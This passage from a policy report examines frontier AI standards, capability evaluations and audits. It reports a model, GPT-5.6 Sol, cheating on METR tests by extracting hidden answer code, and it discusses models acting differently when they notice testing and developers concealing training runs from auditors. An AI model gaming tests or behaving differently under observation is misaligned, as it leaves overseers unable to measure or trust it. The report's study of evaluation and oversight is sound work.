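CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the process. In October 2025, they described an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in the Enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the Enquiry are then left for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that critics also objected to a smaller drafting group, and that some drafters inside the two organisations expected the changes to seriously harm standardisation.

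The shortcut intensified an older complaint that the process is not inclusive enough. According to CEN and CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter*, the Commission's 2023 request required effective participation by all interested groups. In a presentation at an event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), trade unions said that only "professional" standardisers had the resources to take part. National bodies cast the votes, so the unions would need an expert in each of 34 national committees, and they have far fewer. The European Ombudsman has also opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process.

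In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Late standards contributed to this delay in binding law, which is a reason for caution about any frontier rule that depends on an unwritten standard.

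EN 18286 has been approved. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, a little over three years after the first request, so the standard seems not to have used the shortcut of skipping that vote. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, calls it a harmonised standard and dates its entry into force to 14 October 2026. But CEN still marked it "Not Harmonized" in June, and the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal, not on the standard's own date.

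None of this work is specific to frontier models. The AI Act also allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models, but there is no public sign that it has done so, and ETUC's list of JTC 21 projects contains no standard devoted to them. Frontier developers in Europe therefore have the Code but, for now, no harmonised standard that could replace it.

### Projects aimed at the frontier

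The most direct attempt at a formal standard is the American project INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join the project. The standard is meant to cover all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems, including the danger that they help create cyber or biological threats. INCITS has not published a draft that outsiders could assess.

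INCITS's AI committee also represents the United States in SC 42, so it could propose an American standard there as an international one, though adoption would not be automatic. If INCITS finished the standard at the end of 2027 and SC 42 took it up immediately on its shortest ordinary timetable, the international version would appear in mid-2029.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the early stages by writing "zero drafts", nearly complete texts that it prepares with public input and then gives to the standards committees as a starting point. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) outlines a standard on testing AI. The finished draft would go to the INCITS committee and then, if the committee agreed, to SC 42, where NIST would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

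The outline is deliberately general. NIST says the field is changing too fast to standardise specific test methods, so it leaves those to an appendix. The main text would define terms such as "testing" and "validation" and help organisations choose an approach. Comments closed on 12 September 2025. In July 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's Standard for AI testing, evaluation, verification* still listed NIST as processing them. Trackers can lag, but if this one is current, the project has been at this stage for ten months, which is not fast for a scheme intended to save time.

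In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that frontier developers support, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It compared a frontier model with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The diagnostic software's inputs and outputs are known, so a tester can list in advance what to check. Nobody can write an equally complete list for a model that answers questions on any subject and operates a computer.

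The Forum has published four technical reports, on risks and thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards, and third-party assessments. They are closer to current practice than anything SC 42 has produced. But the Forum's own members would have to follow any resulting rules, and no national bodies voted on the reports.

The Linux Foundation announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 and hosts it. Appia will write free specifications that turn general standards into criteria an assessor can check (Linux Foundation, 2026). One layer will set out requirements and guidance, and another will explain how to assess them. Appia has thirteen initial members. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft supply AI models and platforms, and Arm designs chips. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Ericsson and Mastercard deploy AI in industry, telecoms and payments. Nemko and Naaia assess AI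 systems, and Armilla AI insures them. The initial members do not include Anthropic, Meta, xAI, or any government or civil society group, though Appia says it will set up an advisory board to include such groups.

Appia's main idea is that companies should pass evidence down the supply chain. If OpenAI shows that a model meets certain criteria, a company that builds a medical assistant on the model could reuse that evidence and test only its own additions, which would avoid a lot of duplicated work. Reuse would suit some properties better than others because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a finished system often behaves differently from the model inside it. Evidence about how a developer protects a model from theft might still apply, but evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests might not hold after a customer's changes.

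OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia as a way for national and international institutions to trust each other's work. Appia has not yet achieved this. At its launch, it had a white paper and a plan, and its members were only beginning to draft specifications. Appia says that meeting these specifications will be a technical result with no legal status unless a law gives it one. Guidelight, a nonprofit, also works on standards for frontier AI.

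### Whether formal bodies should standardise the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that standards bodies such as ISO confine themselves to "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to industry consortia and government AI institutes. They argue that these bodies are slow, that their participants are unrepresentative, and that technical committees are poorly equipped to settle questions of value.

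The paper's argument about values is weaker for catastrophic risk than for fairness in language models, the subject of its 50 interviews, and the paper does not claim that this case is representative. Countries disagree on what fairness means. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy an AI system built to an American rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the most favoured group's. By contrast, hardly any government wants models that help amateurs make biological weapons. Countries still disagree on how small the chance of that must be, and on how much useful capability they would give up to reduce it. A committee of engineers can define how to express the risk, but it has no particular authority to choose the limit.

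Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from standards work, but this evidence is partly out of date. OpenAI now says that it takes part in SC 42, and it sent its head of AI standards to the New Delhi panel. Having more developers take part adds knowledge of how frontier models work, but it could also widen the gap that one interviewee described between company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards and civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process, and SC 42's shortest timetable is 18 months. Some interviewees said that efforts at inclusion had slowed the work because new arrivals reopened points that the others had nearly settled.

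The argument about speed is the strongest, at least for standards that contain a number. Suppose an SC 42 proposal specified the training compute needed for some dangerous capability. If that amount halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for general language performance, the figure would be about five times too high after 18 months and 23 times too high after 36. ISO normally reviews a published standard every five years. It can revise one sooner, but that also requires consensus. Less formal processes are quicker. For example, the drafters of the EU's Code started in autumn 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

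Rules about process go out of date far more slowly. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to require developers to justify their thresholds, connect test results to likelihood and severity, say in advance which results would stop a release, and report the risk that remains after safeguards. These requirements would have suited the models of 2023 and will probably suit those of 2029. They combine the discipline of the risk standards with the capability thresholds and triggers for further testing in the companies' frameworks.

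The two Oxford papers, both co-written by Marta Ziosi, differ less than their conclusions suggest. The paper by Roberts and Ziosi, like the other, favours high-level standards for processes and management. The two disagree on whether a formal standards body should address newly emerging risks at all, as INCITS now proposes to do. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said in New Delhi that best practices for frontier risk had converged enough to "graduate into actual formal standards".

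Developers' frameworks increasingly share a structure, but some have one threshold for each danger and others have several. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to work out what twelve companies had committed to. The frameworks have enough in common to support a standard on how to set and defend a threshold, but not one on where the threshold should be.

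Meserole made a similar distinction between processes, which can stay fixed in a standard for years, and evaluations, which have to change with the models. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, said at a 2026 standards summit that standards "don't tell you how to measure good", as White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. If formal bodies write the process and consortia write the tests, the tests may get the least outside scrutiny even though they determine whether a model passes.

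Appia could try to turn its specifications into international standards through the PAS route of SC 42's parent committee. The Joint Development Foundation, the arm of the Linux Foundation that houses Appia, has used this route before to turn a format for listing software components into ISO/IEC 5962. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts are still slow by the standards of AI development and risk letting companies capture the result. Government AI institutes would be a more independent source of tests, but the paper found their links with the standards bodies weak. Without agreed tests that are kept up to date, two developers could both conform to the same ISO process while measuring the same dangerous skill in different ways.

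## How dangerous capabilities are measured, and why results differ

A rule might require a developer to stop if its model can solve 75% of a set of hacking tasks. The rule works only if two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same model. But testers who choose different tasks, give the model different tools or disagree about what counts as cheating can report very different scores, even if neither makes a mistake.

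The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the evaluation network) is the main international attempt to narrow these differences. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator in December 2025, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

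In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises outside evaluators on running existing tests that a computer can score, and it builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI opened for comment in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft's practices as voluntary. The network's document does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a novice. These evaluations bear most directly on the dangers that the laws list, but they share many steps with the tests the document covers.

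Members have also run three joint testing exercises. The second, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested safeguards in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. The third and largest, in 2025, tested AI agents. The United States is not listed as a participant in either.

### Defining the danger and choosing the tasks

"Good at hacking" is too vague to measure. The network asks evaluators to say why they are testing, define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately. A usable definition might be "can break into an unfamiliar server and read a protected file without human help". A written quiz on computer security would not measure that ability, because a model may correctly describe an attack and still be unable to carry it out.

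Tests of weapons knowledge have a similar problem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which the US government recently renamed CAISSI. Scale wants to know how much a model could help a novice. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but that score does not measure how much further a novice would get with a model than with a search engine. Measuring that would take an experiment with human volunteers.

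The network wants evaluators to choose tasks by reading the questions themselves where possible, checking that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard, and making sure there are enough of them. Difficulty is hard to judge. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the report NIST AI 800-3, describes tests of 22 models. On one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

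In the hacking part of the third joint exercise, the choice of tasks affected success more than anything else the testers examined. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that a model anonymised as Model E solved 67.5% of the hacking puzzles in the Intercode collection but only 10.5% of those in Cybench. A rule that set its limit at solving half of all "hacking tasks" would block Model E if it were tested on Intercode but allow it if it were tested on Cybench.

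### Letting the model show what it can do

A language model by itself only produces text. To test it as an agent, evaluators need a harness, which is software that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. They also write the instructions and decide how long the model may keep trying. If they do this badly, a capable model can look harmless. Getting a model to show its full ability is called capability elicitation.

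The network says evaluators should score every model in the same way but can vary the prompts and settings to find the most each model can do. That is normally the aim when testing for a dangerous capability, since a criminal would also look for the prompt that works best.

However, an evaluator who adjusts a prompt until the model does well on certain tasks, and then reports the score on those same tasks, will overstate what the model can do elsewhere. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator with 100 tasks would then have only 20 to 30 for the final score, which is too few for precision, so careful elicitation needs a large supply of tasks.

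In the third exercise, testers gave two models the same puzzles under different conditions. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help. Model E's score on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, and when the prompt also included a worked example, Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8%. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. A higher "temperature", the setting that makes a model's output more varied, worsened Model E's performance according to the full report, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a web summary of the same work, says it was Model F's.

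These effects were fairly small, but they come from only two models, which each failed about nine in ten Cybench puzzles. UK AISI warns that a low token limit could hide a stronger model's ability.

### Running the test and scoring it

The network advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, keep complete logs of what the model saw and did, and record the model version, the company serving it, the prompts and the settings. Logs can reveal faults in the test itself. In the third exercise, the two models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed. The published scores may therefore understate what these two models could do, although a better model would probably have found a way round the faults.

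Models are also inconsistent across attempts at the same task. In repeated attempts at Intercode's 79 tasks, Model E had mixed results on 39, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others, and Model F had mixed results on 45. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as success. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score is 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The average is the right figure for a customer who needs reliable software, but an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught cares more about the chance of succeeding at least once.

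A computer can check whether a model has found a hidden file, but other results call for judgement, and evaluators often use a second language model as the judge. The third exercise compared two such judges with human annotators on transcripts, in nine languages, of agents dealing with fraud and private data. One judge disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, so relying on them would make an agent look safer than the humans thought it was. The network tells evaluators to check any automated judge against human scores on a representative sample.

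Singapore ran the main tests in this part of the exercise, while other members translated tasks and marked transcripts. The results are therefore better evidence of whether judges agree about a transcript than of whether separate laboratories get the same score. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes in charge also ran the models in all three exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks for the third exercise, but the researchers found no record of it running a model.

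### How sure a tester can be

Suppose two testers each give a model 100 hacking tasks. One finds that it solves 80 and the other finds that it solves 72. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to stray by chance. For a proportion p on n tasks, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 4 percentage points, for the first tester's score and about 4.5 points for the second's. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap between the scores is √(4² + 4.5²), or about 6 points. By the usual convention, a gap must be about twice its standard error to count as reliable, which here means nearly 12 points. This gap is 8 points, only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

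Neither tester can tell whether the model has reached a limit of 75%, either. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the first tester's runs from 72% to 88% and the second's from 63% to 81%. With 100 tasks, a score of 65 or lower would put the whole interval below the limit, and a score of 83 or higher would put it above. Any score from 66 to 82 is inconclusive, so whoever writes a rule with such a limit has to decide whether a model scoring in that range counts as having reached it.

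The formula treats the 100 tasks as a random sample from a much larger class of similar tasks. NIST distinguishes performance across that larger class ("generalized accuracy") from performance on the particular questions in a test ("benchmark accuracy"), and the two need different calculations.

If the model always solves 70 of the 100 tasks, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time, its expected score is 80. For a tester who cares only about these 100 tasks, only the 20 inconsistent ones make the score vary, so the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 4. Running every task ten times reduces it to 0.7. But a tester who wants to estimate performance on hacking tasks in general still has a standard error of 3.4 points after those runs, because the model has tried only 100 different tasks.

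This can change the conclusion about the two testers' results. If both gave this model the same 100 tasks, an 8-point gap would be about 2.5 times its standard error. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation, and the testers should look for a difference in their set-ups.

NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a model answers correctly equal its ability minus the question's difficulty, so it has a 50% chance when the two are equal. The method can give narrower confidence intervals, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. It also separates differences between questions from models' inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on logic problems and on questions about simple tables,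 but they answered each logic problem less consistently. Inconsistency matters for dangerous skills because an attacker may succeed by asking again.

### Two cases where the method moved the result

METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's ability at software work as a "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates how long a task can take people before the model's success rate drops to half.

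In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
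| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under a rule with a 50-hour limit, the model would pass on METR's usual method but fail on the other two estimates. More than one approach is defensible, because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the work, but it has shown a worrying ability to break into the place where the answer is kept. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

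The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI must work out without instructions. The games show how much a harness can affect a score, although they do not measure a dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score rose to 38.3%.

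OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later also found that the harness had a big effect. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the newer model 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. These were the best results on each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

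ARC Prize will report both kinds of score, clearly labelled. Scores from the standard harness compare models under the same conditions, while the others show what a model can do with its developer's tools. The second kind is usually more relevant to a safety limit, since people who misuse a model may have those tools too. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the latter came from the standard harness.

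### Why tests wear out

If a model's training text includes a test's questions or answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability, a problem called contamination. The usual defence is to keep the test secret. Scale withholds DualChem's data for this reason, and MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST scheme, started in July 2026, that tests models on data kept out of their training.

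Secrecy makes international recognition of test results harder, because a foreign institute that cannot see the questions cannot check them or repeat the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal to publish an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related questions. Institutes that want to rely on one another's results would probably have to share some of that material in confidence.

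Tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Once the best models all score near the top, a test is "saturated" and no longer separates them. A low score on an easy test can still be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, but a near-perfect score doesn't show how far the skill extends beyond the hardest task. For example, METR's tasks take a person at most a day, so they cannot support a reliable estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete tasks that take a person 270 hours. SC 42 develops standards slowly enough that a fixed list of tasks in one could be obsolete by the time it is published.

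Finally, a model may behave differently if a task seems like a test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. The network asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has noticed it is being tested, and to discuss how this affects the result. But a model may notice without saying so, and researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this. More broadly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are of much use beyond the specific settings of the test.

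### What a standard could settle now

Standards bodies could already standardise the testing procedure. They could require evaluators to define the capability before testing it, keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for reported scores, check automated judges' scores against human ones, and give a confidence interval with every score. They could also require each report to specify the versions of the model and the test, the harness and tools, the prompts, the number of attempts, the token limit, whether safeguards were on, and how the evaluator scored cheating. Results would still differ between testers, but a regulator in another country could use these details to see why.

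Much of the procedure is already the same in the network's document and NIST's draft. The draft also has a section on analysing and reporting results, whereas the network left interpretation out of its first document. UK AISI says the network will next focus particularly on agents.

Pass marks for dangerous capabilities are not ready, because there is no agreed way to convert a test score, such as one on Cybench, into the likelihood of a serious attack. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system and then several agents together. A government that needs a limit now could still write one if it named the test, the harness and the scoring rule, stated whether uncertain results count for or against the developer, and set an expiry date. The limit would reflect how much risk that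 government was willing to accept, and other governments could reasonably choose different ones.

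## How a frontier developer is audited

Auditors examine whether the developer sells the same version of a model that the testers saw, whether its staff use a less restricted one, and whether anybody at the company would act on a bad result. A score on a hacking test can't establish any of this, because it describes one model in one set-up.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a frontier developer against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025, though a few reviews had come close.

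### What a test leaves out

An auditor examines a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Hardware matters because even an unannounced large training run uses computing power that somebody has to account for. The auditor examines management to learn who can stop a release and what incentives people had when they wrote the safety documents.

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a sound test of one component can mislead people about the whole company:

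- The testers examine the flagship product while a riskier research model or customised version runs elsewhere in the company.
- The developer changes a filter, a tool or the model's standing instructions after the test.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but helps with the same work as part of an agent that carries out many small steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are not. A thief could run stolen weights without any of the safeguards.

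The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July breach at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment more narrowly. It says that outside assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. The Forum describes assessments of models and their safeguards, but says less about how a company makes decisions.

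An audit report should state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, how confident it is, and what the company should fix. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the company's board gets the full report and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The company may correct factual errors in the draft. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors do. The weak point is that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, so for now an auditor mostly measures a company against its own promises.

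### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to elicit; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
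| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; logs, incident records and safety documents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
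| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a reader who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government.

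The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI because this level matches the best current practice and needs no new technology. It also recommends that the most advanced developers reach AAL-2 soon, on the grounds that more capable systems are more dangerous and that stronger checks are worth more where an undetected error would do more harm. This group could include, for example, any company that in the past year has produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art.

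The authors expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect secrets and standardise methods. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, also assuming prompt investment, but called both dates uncertain.

The cost estimates are also very rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of that. Cost is therefore a weak objection to AAL-2 for large developers, but a stronger one for a small company near the frontier, which might give up on launching a product.

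Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a bigger market for audits. But the paper is frank about how little the cheapest audit can establish, which suggests it was not written to sell audits.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from using its model to make biological weapons.

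An AAL-1 team has a few weeks and can send requests to several versions of the model. The team first switches off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. If the model doesn't help someone make a weapon even without the classifiers, the safeguards hardly matter yet. If it does help, the team switches the classifiers back on and tries to get past them.

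Suppose the team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that attacks of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The tests support the claim that the safeguards make misuse difficult, but not that they prevent it.

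The developer might reply that it bans suspicious users long before their hundredth attempt. An AAL-1 auditor can read the policy and ask senior staff about it, but largely has to take their word that it works.

An AAL-2 team spends months on the same claim. It repeats a sample of the developer's own biological tests to see whether the company reported only the favorable results. It compares statistical signatures of the model's output to check that customers get the version the auditors tested. It also reads incident records and release decisions, and interviews the people who handle the alerts. The team could then find problems that testing the model could not reveal, such as a three-week backlog in the team responsible for bans, or a manager who switched off the classifier for an important customer.

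AAL-2 still depends on sampling. Suppose the developer runs 50 versions of the model for different customers and the auditor examines 10 at random. If one version lacks the classifier, the auditor has an 80% chance of missing it. If five versions lack it, the chance of missing all five falls to about 31%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated carelessness than at catching a single exception, especially one that somebody is hiding.

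In the AAL-2 report, the auditors might conclude that the safeguards worked as described in the systems they sampled and that staff followed the release procedure. This conclusion is weaker than the developer's original claim, but it could be much more useful to a foreign regulator than a record of 300 failed attacks.

### How much an outsider gets to see

The EU's Code generally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators if they can find qualified ones. It also requires them to give these evaluators "appropriate" access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. It does not define what these terms mean for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a level for each:

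| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: examine all internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Very large jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

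The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they expect it to change as practice improves. Their access levels describe what the evaluator receives, whereas assurance levels describe how far others can trust the conclusion. The two scales also don't correspond exactly. Brundage and colleagues include access to the scores behind the model's word choices in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues count word probabilities as grey-box access, which belongs to AL2.

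The time evaluators are given matters as much as their access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest category in their scheme, more than 20 working days, gives evaluators time to design their own tests, fix faults and repeat the runs.

The case for giving evaluators deeper access is stronger when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine what happens inside such a model as well as what it writes.

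Developers reasonably object that such access can leak secrets. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. A model version without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack, and an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Companies in other industries have long shown confidential accounts to auditors and let hired hackers probe their networks. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of every file opened, document rooms on the company's premises, and software that lets evaluators run internal tests without holding the weights. These measures should work well for documents and interviews, but remote white-box testing is less proven. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues,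 the trials covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Most outside evaluators work under private contracts, so readers often can't tell what the developer allowed them to do. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by eight organisations including METR, RAND and Transluce, wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum terms. Under the standard, evaluators must have enough technical access for the property they are testing, be free to choose their own methods, and receive payment that doesn't depend on the results. They must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Brundage and colleagues also use AEF-1 to judge whether a published assessment says who did it, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

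Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. He says they cover current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. In his reading, they require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but do not expressly forbid control by one. He also says they are lenient about family ties and friendships and do not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

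He illustrates this with a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father was also asked to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there.

The forum could close several of these gaps by redrafting, such as by asking about job offers. Another of Bak-Coleman's complaints is harder to fix, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, whatever it discloses. His opponents largely agree. Brundage and colleagues concede that a fixed fee is not enough if the auditor thinks future work or access depends on a favourable report.

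### What financial auditing has and has not fixed

Financial auditing is the best-documented case of this problem. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse led to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and to a public board that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

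Financial auditing now has fairly clear rules on independence. Auditors may not hold a direct financial stake in a client, must keep audits separate from consulting, and must wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally.

Even under these rules, the company still usually chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that the profession still struggles with conflicts of interest and with auditors who follow procedure but miss the larger problem. The public also tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less, a mismatch known as the "expectations gap".

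Frontier AI auditors also have few potential clients, which makes it harder for them to stay independent. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, for equal fees, would get 20% from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%, and there may not be eleven frontier developers willing to hire it. The firm could take on other work, or regulators could set a higher limit, though a higher limit would protect independence less.

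Changing who pays the auditors would do more. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors itself, so that an auditor wouldn't risk losing a contract by writing a harsh report. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. This grew into the TÜV inspection system.

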